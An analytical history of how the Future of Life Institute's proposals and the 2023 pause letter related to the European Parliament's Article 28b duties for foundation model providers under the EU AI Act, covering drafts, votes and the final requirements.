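# The Future of Life Institute and the European Parliament's 2023 Foundation Model Amendments

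## General-purpose AI in the draft AI Act before ChatGPT, and FLI's 2022 proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a version with a new Article 28b, which put duties on the makers of foundation models (large models, such as GPT-4, that other firms adapt to many tasks). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had argued since 2021 that the Act should cover such systems. Assessing FLI's part in the outcome requires knowing what the bill said, and what FLI had asked for, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

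For an EU law of this kind, the Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of national government ministers, then each adopt a position on it. The two have equal standing, as the Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* notes. Once both have a position, negotiators from all three institutions meet behind closed doors, in talks called trilogues, and agree on the final law.

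In the Parliament, an MEP called the rapporteur leads the work on a bill. The AI Act had two because two committees shared it. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, was rapporteur for the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, was rapporteur for the civil liberties committee. The other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them. The rapporteurs publish a draft report, MEPs propose amendments, and the rapporteurs merge those amendments into compromise texts before a vote.

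### A law that sorted AI by its use

The Commission wanted the rules to depend on risk. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes four tiers: banned uses, high-risk uses with heavy requirements, limited-risk uses with some transparency duties, and all other uses, which carry no specific obligations. Most of the substantive rules concern the high-risk tier, where the provider (the company or person that develops a system and puts it on the market) must meet requirements on matters such as technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

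A system's tier depended largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intended, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that the proposal relied heavily on this notion. It made the tier clear for software sold to screen job applicants, but not for a language model, since the same model can draft a job advert, summarise a medical note or write a poem. General-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI that can do many distinct tasks, including some its maker did not plan for, had no obvious place in the scheme.

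The Council took up the problem in November 2021, during Slovenia's rotating presidency. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) contained a new Article 52a and an accompanying recital (an explanatory paragraph). They treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, so putting one on the market triggered no duties. Anyone who then used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, became the provider and took on the provider's obligations. The maker of the underlying system was expected to cooperate "as appropriate". The same approach applied whether or not the software was open source.

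This arrangement was legally tidy, but in practice a small company that built a recruitment tool on someone else's language model would be responsible for the whole system, including the parts it had not made and could not inspect. FLI focused most of its 2022 work on this arrangement.

### FLI's early work on the Act

The Future of Life Institute lists two people as contacts for its work on the Act. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, directed its European policy and later its policy work worldwide. Risto Uuk researched EU policy-making and had earlier researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission. The organisation is listed in the EU's transparency register, the public list of groups that lobby the EU institutions. Its other European priority was the regulation of autonomous weapons.

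On 4 August 2021, less than four months after the Commission's proposal, FLI published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*. According to a reader's notes, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, FLI pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which often completed sentences about Muslims with shootings and bombs. FLI asked for a risk assessment covering all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and for attention to harms that are small for each person but large for a society. It also wanted the planned European AI Board to have the power to change the Act by itself. The reader found that last idea risky and thought the proposals thin on practical detail, which seems fair, since a requirement to assess "all" uses of GPT-3 does not include a method for doing so.

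FLI also set up a website with the text of the Act, analyses and legislative news. *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021), a page dated 27 August 2021, offers a newsletter every two weeks. FLI now counts over 40,000 subscribers and calls the newsletter the go-to resource for EU policymakers. The figure is recent and the description is FLI's own, so neither measures the newsletter's reach in 2022. Anyone who followed the bill through the site was relying on a reference work run by an organisation with a stake in the bill's content.

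By March 2022 FLI had moved from general requests to draft legislation. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) opened with four articles on general-purpose systems and also covered manipulation, whistleblowers, conflicts of interest and many other subjects. FLI also proposed that the AI Board monitor general-purpose systems, citing the discovery that GPT-3 could do arithmetic once it passed a certain size. Two months later FLI published the four articles separately, with a longer explanation of the technology.

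### The May 2022 paper, article by article

The Future of Life Institute's separate paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), begins with a definition for Article 3. It defines a general-purpose AI system as one "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as image and speech recognition, question answering or translation, and able to have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". The list of functions repeats the one in the Council's recital of November 2021. The phrase about multiple purposes responds to the Slovenian presidency's conclusion in that recital that such broad systems had no intended purpose. FLI concluded from the same breadth that they had many. Because the Act's duties depend on a system's purpose, this disagreement determines whether the maker has any duties.

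FLI illustrated the point with two image recognition systems, one that spots skin cancer and one that spots potholes. Each has one intended purpose, a single system that did both would have two, and a general-purpose system has many more. FLI left open how many tasks make a system general. Its examples of influential general-purpose systems included GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2, but also AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, so the boundary was not sharp.

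Below the definition, FLI wrote that Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right European People's Party, had "suggested a version of this recommendation" in his first draft opinion for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. The March paper already contained the same sentence. It notes a similarity between the two proposals, but FLI did not explain how the similarity arose.

The new Article 4a set out six duties. A provider of a general-purpose system would have to:

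- comply with Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- comply with the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible";
- assess the reasonably foreseeable misuse of the system;
- give users and others in the supply chain instructions and safety information;
- check regularly for new risks, including any that come to light through novel uses;
- register the system in the EU's database.

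FLI did not explain why the first duty was absolute while the second required only best efforts. A likely reason is that a developer can test whether a model is accurate or easy to attack without knowing its final use, whereas human oversight, for example, depends on who oversees the model and what it is used for. On misuse, FLI borrowed from product safety law, under which manufacturers are already expected to consider foreseeable use. It conceded that nobody can foresee every application but argued that the developer is best placed to try.

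Article 4b was the most demanding of the four. It would require a general-purpose system to undergo a conformity assessment before going on sale, involving a "notified body", an accredited outside organisation that checks whether products meet the law. The assessment would cover the provider's quality management and technical documentation, after which the provider could affix the CE mark used on toys and electrical goods. The Commission's draft let the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products, so FLI was proposing a stricter procedure for general-purpose systems than for many of the high-risk products that might be built on them. FLI said that third-party assessment would "guarantee" to European users that these systems were accurate, robust and secure, which is a strong claim for a procedure based on management systems and paperwork.

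Article 4c dealt with the supply chain. Under Article 28 of the Commission's draft, a company that sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed its purpose or substantially modified it took on the duties of a provider. FLI wanted such a company to count as "one of the providers" of a general-purpose system, with the original developer also remaining responsible. But a second sentence made this less clear by saying that the developer was the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply". The developer could have argued that it was therefore no longer responsible once a customer adapted the model.

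FLI's case for these proposals relied on the burden that small firms would otherwise face. It took the core of this argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. If the law exempted the maker of a model, a company building on it would have to bring the whole product up to the high-risk standard, which might be an enormous burden or technically impossible for a start-up. The start-up did not build the model and, in FLI's view, could not understand the full scope of its risks. Even if the maker were willing to help, the start-up would depend on that help and have no proper means of redress when the model caused damage. Some European firms would then avoid the best models, and innovation would concentrate further among the developers, whom FLI described as almost exclusively large American and Chinese companies. A single assessment by the model's maker would spare hundreds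 of companies from attempting the same work.

FLI's own Article 4c would have left many downstream companies with provider duties too, so the saving depends on how much of their checking an assessment of the base model could replace, and FLI did not estimate that.

The Future of Life Institute's paper gave the anti-Muslim bias that researchers had found in GPT-3 as its example of a shared flaw. It noted that one language system can serve as the foundation for several hundred applied models, from chatbots to translation tools, so a bias in the base could surface in news articles, teaching materials and customer service. The small firms experimenting with the system might be the first to discover it. FLI did not trace the bias through any actual set of products, but the mechanism is plausible. The paper's concerns about bias, leaked personal data, extremist content and costs to small businesses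 are strikingly ordinary for an organisation devoted to extreme risks.

In June, Uuk took the same case to a wider public in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), which argued that the Council's first compromise text still failed to address the harms from general-purpose systems. Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which broadly agreed with FLI that the Act should cover these systems but favoured different drafting. In May, ICCL (2022) had proposed deleting the words "for a given set of objectives" from the Act's definition of AI, so that systems with no fixed use would fall under the ordinary rules and no special provision would be necessary.

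### The industry's objections

On 27 September 2022, BSA (2022), the business software industry's trade association, published a joint statement with nine other associations. They urged the EU to reject the proposals, then circulating in both the Council and Parliament, to bring general-purpose AI into the Act. They argued that covering these systems would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI, severely affect open-source development in Europe, and undermine the uptake of AI and innovation.

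The first two objections apply directly to FLI's text, although the statement did not single it out. Under FLI's Article 4a, a model used only to translate restaurant menus would carry the same six duties as one that sorted asylum claims. There is no good justification for that in a law that regulates uses. FLI in effect replied that a system's breadth is itself a risk, because nobody knows in advance which uses a flaw will affect. The strength of this reply depends on how far a maker can find and fix flaws without knowing the use, and neither side offered much evidence on this in 2022.

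FLI's arguments are less effective against the open-source objection. FLI wrote as if providers were multinationals that could afford an outside assessor, and its draft articles contained no exception for a university group or volunteer project that released a model for free. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, made a related complaint about the Council's text, saying that the effect on open source was unknown and that the EU should carry out an impact assessment first. It also warned that Europe could be cut off from systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas.

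The two camps appealed to a similar principle but disagreed about who should bear the duties. *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022) reported that BSA wanted compliance duties to go to the entities best placed to meet them. FLI justified its own articles by saying that the original creators, meaning the companies that trained the models, were "best suited" to assess their systems. The associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act, and so to keep the duties with whoever chose a high-risk use.

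### Where Parliament and Council stood at the end of 2022

Benifei and Tudorache (2022), the Parliament's two leaders on the bill, set out their first amendments over more than 150 pages in *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* on 20 April 2022. None of the amendments dealt with general-purpose AI, according to the think tank Open Future. FLI had already written its March paper, which contained four ready-made articles.

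In their explanatory statement (European Parliament, 2022), the co-rapporteurs wrote that the law should not exclude any type of AI system in advance, "including general purpose AI". They added that a provider that could not, for objective reasons, fulfil its obligations should be able to agree with its users to share them. Campaigners welcomed this position, and *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*, a civil-society statement published by Scoop, credits the rapporteurs with resisting industry pressure for loopholes. But refusing an exemption did not solve the original problem, because a system without an intended purpose still did not fit any risk tier. The co-rapporteurs also explained that the draft covered the points on which they "could easily agree", which left many others to settle later.

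The Council, meanwhile, had reversed its position. France and then the Czech Republic rewrote the Slovenian text during their presidencies, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 25 November, gave general-purpose systems their own section. Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December (Council of the EU, 2022). The high-risk requirements would apply to any general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. To address the problem of purpose, the drafters specified that, for these systems, any reference to the intended purpose would mean their possible high-risk uses.

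The duties would apply only after the Commission had adapted the requirements to general-purpose systems through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation, which it would have to adopt within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers would assess their own compliance, without a notified body. They would also have to give downstream providers the information those firms needed to comply, subject to trade secret protection.

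The Council's text would exempt a provider from all of these duties if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, could not rely on it if it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system, and had to act against misuse on learning of it. Under a strict reading of the second condition, the exemption would rarely cover a model that anyone can ask to do almost anything. A looser reading would let a provider take a large model out of the section altogether by adding a paragraph to its terms of service, and a company that ignored the paragraph would carry the risk.

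The Council had prepared this text before ChatGPT's launch and adopted it six days after. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to Gstrein and colleagues. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU proposes amendments to draft AI Act* (2022) noted in December 2022 that the Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin. Its committees had tentatively scheduled a vote for the first quarter of 2023.

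## How the Parliament's text was written between March and June 2023

The committees missed their first-quarter date in large part because of ChatGPT. In February 2023, Tudorache still expected to leave generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) largely out of the bill. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, Coulter and Mukherjee's reconstruction of the drafting for Reuters, quotes the MEP as saying that it was "not going to be covered" in depth and adding, "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator."

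According to eco's *Highlights from the Past Weeks* (2023), a newsletter of the German internet industry association, the co-rapporteurs were still working on proposals for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT when MEPs held a political meeting on 15 February. The MEPs got through only half the agenda at that meeting.

### The first draft, 14 March

Benifei and Tudorache presented those proposals on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Meyer (2023) summarised them for Fortune in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, drawing on a report by the Brussels news site Euractiv. The co-rapporteurs defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This resembles the definition Stanford researchers gave in 2021 when they coined the term "foundation model". FLI's May 2022 definition had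 instead listed functions such as translation and image recognition.

Under the co-rapporteurs' proposal, OpenAI would have had to submit GPT-4 to external audits of its performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system produces a given output). Providers would also have had to look for biases in their training data and document any risks they could not mitigate. A company that substantially modified a general-purpose system would have taken on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The co-rapporteurs also wanted international benchmarks for measuring compliance.

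Raiffeisen Bank International's *AI Act and ChatGPT* describes these duties as a selection from the requirements for high-risk systems. The Council had instead extended the high-risk requirements themselves to general-purpose systems. The co-rapporteurs' approach gave the makers of general-purpose models their own list of duties, regardless of how customers used the models.

This draft came out before FLI published its pause letter, so the letter could not have influenced the decision by the Parliament's two lead negotiators to regulate the developers directly and bring in outside auditors. FLI's 2022 paper, which asked for an outside assessment before sale, could have influenced it.

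### The pause letter and the policy paper

The Future of Life Institute's website dates its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), to 22 March. The letter became public about a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the day Bengio, Mila's founder, and others co-signed it. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

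The letter is best known for its questions about whether humanity should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its policy requests were more conventional and included new regulators, an auditing and certification system, liability for harm, and the tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power. FLI did not mention the AI Act in it. By mid-April more than 26,000 people had signed, according to TNW's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*.

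On 12 April FLI followed up with *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which made seven recommendations to governments. FLI called for accredited third parties to audit and certify powerful general-purpose systems before they went into use, and suggested that other countries could base such a mandatory scheme on the "conformity assessments" in the EU's bill. It also recommended that developers of general-purpose systems be strictly liable for harm, even when they were not negligent, and that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment.

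That risk assessment was to ensure that AI labs carried out "diligent know-your-customer checks". Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where banks must establish who their clients are. FLI also wanted cloud companies and large suppliers of specialised computer hardware to carry out these checks, so that nobody could train a very large model unnoticed. FLI revised the paper on 19 April, so some of the text in the revised version may have been added or changed after the 12th.

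The Parliament's negotiators rejected the central demand, a moratorium, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (13 April 2023). Table.Media wrote that it was clear by then that the law would include models like the one behind ChatGPT, but not how it would do so.

### A second campaign, based on present harms

Others also asked the Parliament to cover these systems. Also on 13 April, Hendrix (2023) reported in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* on a policy brief by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere. AI Now studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that build it. Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, had publicly criticised FLI's letter for drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

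The researchers wrote that general-purpose models had already caused demonstrable damage, and that a company building an application on a flawed model cannot properly repair the flaw. They wanted regulation to start with the model's development and not to let developers escape responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer. They aimed this last demand at the kind of exemption the Council had adopted in December.

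Motoring.co.za's *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the researchers thought EU action could "set the regulatory tone" for the world. More than 60 experts co-signed the brief, according to Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to the negotiators that August. Much of the brief's reasoning resembles FLI's 2022 argument about biased base models and the start-ups that inherit the bias, so an MEP who accepted that argument in April 2023 could have taken it from either group or from neither.

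### The compromise text of 14 April

The next draft, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, came two days after FLI's policy paper and one day after the brief. It revised an earlier version, so parts of it are probably older than both. It contained a full Article 28b, headed "Obligations of the provider of a foundational model".

The drafters kept the March definition almost word for word but applied it to a new term, "foundational model". They also added a recital to exclude simple multi-purpose systems that could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The exclusion partly addressed the industry's complaint that the law would burden low-risk AI. Open-source developers got no relief, because the duties applied however a provider distributed its model.

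Before releasing a model, a provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also need suitable training data, technical documentation, a quality management system and an entry in an EU database. The external audits suggested in March had become "the involvement of independent experts" in handling risks and evaluating the model. The model would also have to reach appropriate levels of several qualities, including "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how readily people can correct a system.

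Other clauses dealt with start-ups that build on models they cannot inspect. A company that sold access to its model over the internet would have to keep helping its customers comply with the AI Act for as long as they used the service. It could avoid this by handing over the model with extensive information about its data and development, or by restricting the service so that customers could comply without help. Article 28a would make unfair contract terms unenforceable when a larger company imposed them on a small one.

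Paragraph 6 contained the customer checks. A provider would have to carry out "know your business customer" checks on random samples of its customers throughout the model's lifetime, covering both the uses they intended and the uses they actually made of it. It would also have to monitor public incidents and notify the national authority of serious ones. Before a downstream provider (a company that builds its own product on the model) could use the model at all, the model's provider had to obtain:

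- its name, address, telephone number and email address;
- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic equivalent;
- its number in a trade register, if it had one;
- a signed commitment to use the model only in line with EU law.

Judging by its wording, the list of required details came from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law obliges online marketplaces to collect nearly the same details from traders who sell through them, and the drafters left the word "trader" in the clause on trade registers. FLI had recommended customer checks by AI labs in its paper of 12 April, and may have encouraged someone to borrow the list.

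Paragraph 6 would also have been very hard to reconcile with open-source release, because someone who posts a model for anyone to download cannot collect identity documents from every company that later builds on it.

If FLI's spring campaign added anything to the April draft, it was most likely the clause on "large training runs", where the timing is more suggestive of influence. The drafters defined these runs as the production of powerful models with computing resources "above a very high threshold". A new EU AI Office would set the threshold, record and monitor known runs, and report each year on foundation models. FLI had asked for oversight of large pools of computing power in the pause letter. Its policy paper also used the phrase "large training runs", but so did many AI governance researchers, some of whom FLI cited. FLI also wanted governments to withhold computing power until a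 developer had completed a risk assessment, whereas the AI Office would only have monitored and reported.

### The letter from twelve MEPs

On 17 April, three days after the compromise text, the MEPs responded publicly to FLI with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. Both co-rapporteurs signed it, along with eight shadow rapporteurs and two MEPs who had led other committees' opinions on the bill. The signatories came from five of the Parliament's seven political groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. No one from The Left or the far-right Identity and Democracy group signed.

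The MEPs wrote that they "took note" of FLI's letter and shared some of its concerns, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", which they did not specify. They agreed with the letter's "core message", which they described as the need for "significant political attention" to the rapid evolution of powerful AI. That is a generous reading, since FLI's headline demand was a halt to training, which the MEPs did not endorse. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post misquoted "significant political attention" as "significant political action", which made the agreement sound stronger than it was.

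The signatories said they were "determined to provide" rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. They explained that the Act dealt with specific high-risk uses and needed a complementary set of preliminary rules for powerful general-purpose systems. The co-rapporteurs had circulated such rules in March, and a complete Article 28b had existed for three days, so the MEPs were publicly committing to something they were already doing. Readers who didn't know of the drafts might have taken the letter as a concession to FLI.

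Most of the remaining text concerned international politics. The MEPs asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI, with an agenda prepared by the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. They also asked companies to be more open with regulators and to keep control of the systems they were building, and urged other countries, including non-democratic ones, to show restraint. FLI's influence is easiest to see here, because the MEPs named its letter and responded to its concern about control.

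Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters he was "delighted" by the reply. In response to the charge of alarmism, he said the MEPs could hold any opinion they liked as long as they did "the right thing". He added that a key goal of the pause letter had been to bring policymaking and regulation into the mainstream conversation. The letter had done so in Brussels within three weeks.

### The late-April deal and the two votes

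The negotiators had planned to confirm an agreement on 19 April, but the meeting became a technical discussion of general-purpose AI, as Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported, and the committees postponed the vote scheduled for 26 April. A revised text circulated the next day, with stricter rules for foundation models than for other general-purpose AI. Some MEPs would have preferred a separate law for general-purpose AI, according to Mangin's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position*, but the political groups reached a deal on 27 April.

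The main duties on developers already existed in outline in March. Coulter and Mukherjee, who interviewed four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks, describe 11 days of hurried drafting, but this is accurate only for the final bargaining over generative AI. Their sources date the co-rapporteurs' proposal on copyright disclosure to 17 April, although the 14 April draft already asked providers to "document and disclose" their use of copyrighted training data. Axel Voss wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission before using their work, but the other negotiators rejected this as too restrictive and a danger to a young industry.

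After the deal, Tudorache told Reuters he was "positively surprised on how we converged rather easily". Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and shadow rapporteur, said people inside and outside the Parliament had called for ChatGPT to be banned or classified as high-risk. She called the compromise "innovation-friendly" because it did neither and instead set transparency and quality requirements.

The negotiators made several changes between the 14 April draft and the votes:

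- **Definitions.** A foundation model became an "AI model" rather than an "AI system", and general-purpose AI systems received a separate definition.
- **Generative AI.** Providers had to design their models in line with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* called this the only significant last-minute change on these models.
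- **Copyright.** Providers now had to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data, as Goodwin (2023) noted.
- **Environment.** Foundation models had to comply with European environmental standards.
- **Independent experts.** Their involvement became one example of an appropriate method, where the April draft had simply required it.
- **Customer checks.** Paragraph 6 disappeared.

Neither Reuters's reconstruction nor Euractiv's report of the deal mentions the removal of the customer checks. The conflict with open source is a plausible explanation for the removal.

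Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* quotes the Parliament's new definition of general-purpose AI as covering a system adaptable to many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". In its April policy paper, FLI repeated a definition it had used before, which covers tasks "for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". The two definitions share an unusual run of eight words, so someone in the Parliament had probably read FLI's definition or a text that drew on it. The practical effect was small, however, because the MEPs attached the duties in Article 28b to foundation models, which they defined in the older Stanford-style terms.

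Shortly before the committee vote, Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* (2023) reported that the text also capped fines for foundation model providers at €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever was higher. On 11 May the two committees approved the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023) described the duties on foundation models as perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts.

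The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (GALA, 2023). Neither count measures support for Article 28b specifically, because MEPs were voting on the whole bill. The groups had also agreed in the April deal not to table alternatives, with a partial exception for the centre-right on biometric identification.

### FLI's direct lobbying

FLI's Tegmark addressed the Parliament's hearing on the AI Act by video link on 21 March 2022 and asked MEPs to apply the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to general-purpose systems (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). This was FLI's first appearance at the Parliament. A month later, the co-rapporteurs published a draft report with no amendments on such systems.

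The best outside account of FLI's standing is a Politico article published before the pause letter and summarised by NEWS.am. Politico reported that FLI's three-person Brussels team had influenced some of the most contested parts of the Act, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, called the team "rather pragmatic", with legal and technical expertise, though "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Zenner worked on the bill for a shadow rapporteur, so this is good evidence that at least one important office listened to FLI, but it does not connect FLI to any sentence of Article 28b. Politico's example involving Tudorache concerned a different issue, a broader ban on AI that manipulates people, which FLI also wanted.

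Much less is recorded about private meetings. MP of the Week's *Brando Benifei* (2026), a database built from the Parliament's official meeting records, lists three meetings between Benifei and FLI, all in February and March 2025. Two were about AI in general or the implementation of the Act, and one was about a separate proposal on liability. The log begins in July 2024, after the Act's adoption, so it does not show whether they met in 2022 or 2023.

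None of these accounts includes FLI's declared lobbying costs for 2022 or 2023. Businesses lobbied on a far larger scale than three people could. PYMNTS reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying, counted at least 565 meetings on the AI Act between MEPs and business interests.

In a July paper for the trilogue negotiators, the Future of Life Institute (2023) welcomed the text the Parliament had adopted, writing that the Parliament "rightfully assigns most responsibility" to the builders of general-purpose systems. The institute also asked for customer checks.

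## What Article 28b required of foundation model providers

The European Parliament (2024) published its adopted amendments in the EU's Official Journal in January 2024. Article 28b has four paragraphs and applies to every provider of a foundation model, so its scope depends first on how "foundation model" is defined.

### Two definitions

The Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The English text calls it "an AI system model", but the word "system" looks like a leftover from the April draft. A general-purpose AI system, by contrast, is a system that people can use in many applications it was not specifically designed for.

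GPT-4 is a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a system that runs on it. MEPs explained in a recital that developers can build both general-purpose and single-purpose systems on a foundation model, and can reuse one model in "countless" products. Defining the model separately let MEPs put duties on the company that trained it without knowing what anyone would build with it. They set no such list of duties for general-purpose systems. Those systems matter mainly in Article 28, under which a company takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk.

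The European Parliament justified the special treatment of foundation models by arguing that downstream providers have no control over how a model is developed and little power against its developer. The MEPs added that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". They kept the April draft's exclusion of narrower models, reasoning that these are easier to interpret and more predictable. But they set no threshold for size or number of tasks, so the developer of a mid-sized model would have had to judge for itself whether the article applied.

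### Duties before release

Under paragraph 1, a provider would have to meet the article's requirements before putting its model on the market or into service. As in the April draft, the requirements would apply however the provider distributed the model. Elsewhere in the bill, the Parliament exempted most free and open-source AI components, but it expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption.

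Paragraph 2 contains seven requirements, lettered (a) to (g). Under point (a), the provider would have to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to document the risks it could not remove. Some of these risks are much easier to test for than others. A developer can measure how often a model gives dangerous medical advice, but it is unclear what test would show that a model is safe for democracy, and the MEPs did not suggest one.

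Point (b) would let providers use only training datasets that had gone through "appropriate data governance measures", including checks on the suitability of the sources and on possible biases. For a model trained on billions of web pages, this would in practice mean sampling and automated filtering.

Point (c) would have required a model to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. Interpretability was the most awkward item, because in 2023 researchers could explain only small parts of how a large language model arrived at its answers. No large model could have complied if "appropriate" meant a high level, and the requirement added little if it meant whatever was achievable at the time. The MEPs seem to have intended the second, looser reading, since they told providers to take into account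 "the generally acknowledged state of the art".

Because points (a) and (c) no longer required independent experts, a provider could run every test itself, decide that the results were good enough and release the model.

The remaining points are more administrative:

- **Energy (d).** The provider would have to use applicable standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, but only once those standards existed. It would also have to design the model so that people could measure and log its energy consumption.
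- **Documentation (e).** Downstream providers would have to receive extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that they could meet their own obligations. Paragraph 3 would oblige the model's provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release.
- **Quality management (f).** The provider would need internal procedures to ensure and record its compliance. The MEPs allowed it "to experiment" in meeting this requirement, presumably because nobody yet had a settled template for doing so.
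- **Registration (g).** The provider would have to enter the model in the EU's database.

### Extra duties for generative AI

Paragraph 4 adds three duties for providers of models used in systems that generate text, images, audio or video. These duties would also apply to a company that specialised someone else's foundation model into a generative system.

The provider would have to comply with Article 52(1), which requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious. In the accompanying recital, the MEPs described the duty differently, as transparency about the fact that an AI system, not a human, generated the content. The binding article requires only disclosure of the interaction, which is much easier than marking every paragraph a chatbot writes. A separate rule on deepfakes would require users of such systems to label certain misleading content.

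The provider would also have to train the model with adequate safeguards against generating content that breaks EU law, without infringing freedom of expression, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its use of copyrighted training data. The MEPs did not define "sufficiently detailed". Copyright arises automatically and Europe has no general register of protected works, so a developer that trained on web pages could not simply look up which ones were protected.

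### Registration, oversight and fines

The entry in the EU database would be public. Annex VIII of the adopted text would require the provider to describe:

- the sources of the training data;
- the model's capabilities and limitations;
- its foreseeable risks, the measures taken against them, and the reasons why any remaining risks could not be mitigated;
- the computing power and time that training required;
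- the model's performance, including on public benchmarks;
- the results of internal and external testing.

This would have been a large change for some companies. OpenAI, for example, had declined to reveal GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction, citing competition and safety.

The AI Office, an independent EU body in Brussels, would monitor foundation models and hold regular talks with their providers about compliance and self-governance. It kept its tasks on large training runs from the April draft. Crossing the threshold for a large run would trigger no extra duties, and developers would not have to announce a run in advance. The AI Office might therefore learn of a run only when the finished model appeared in the database.

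National authorities were responsible for fines. The fine for breaking Article 28b was capped at 2% of worldwide annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €2 billion. The European Parliament set higher caps of 7% for banned uses of AI and 4% for high-risk systems that broke the rules on data or transparency.

### An example: a recruitment tool

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it through an API, which lets other firms' software send text to the model and receive its answers. A small firm uses the API to build a tool that ranks job applications, and an employer buys the tool.

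The model company would have to meet all the requirements in Article 28b, including the duties for generative AI if customers also used its model to generate content. Because the small firm has integrated the model directly into a high-risk system, Article 28 would also require the model company to provide technical documentation, relevant information and the technical access or other help that the firm needs to comply. The two companies would have to specify this help in a written agreement. According to a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself, the help should last as long as the service, with the same exceptions as in the April draft.

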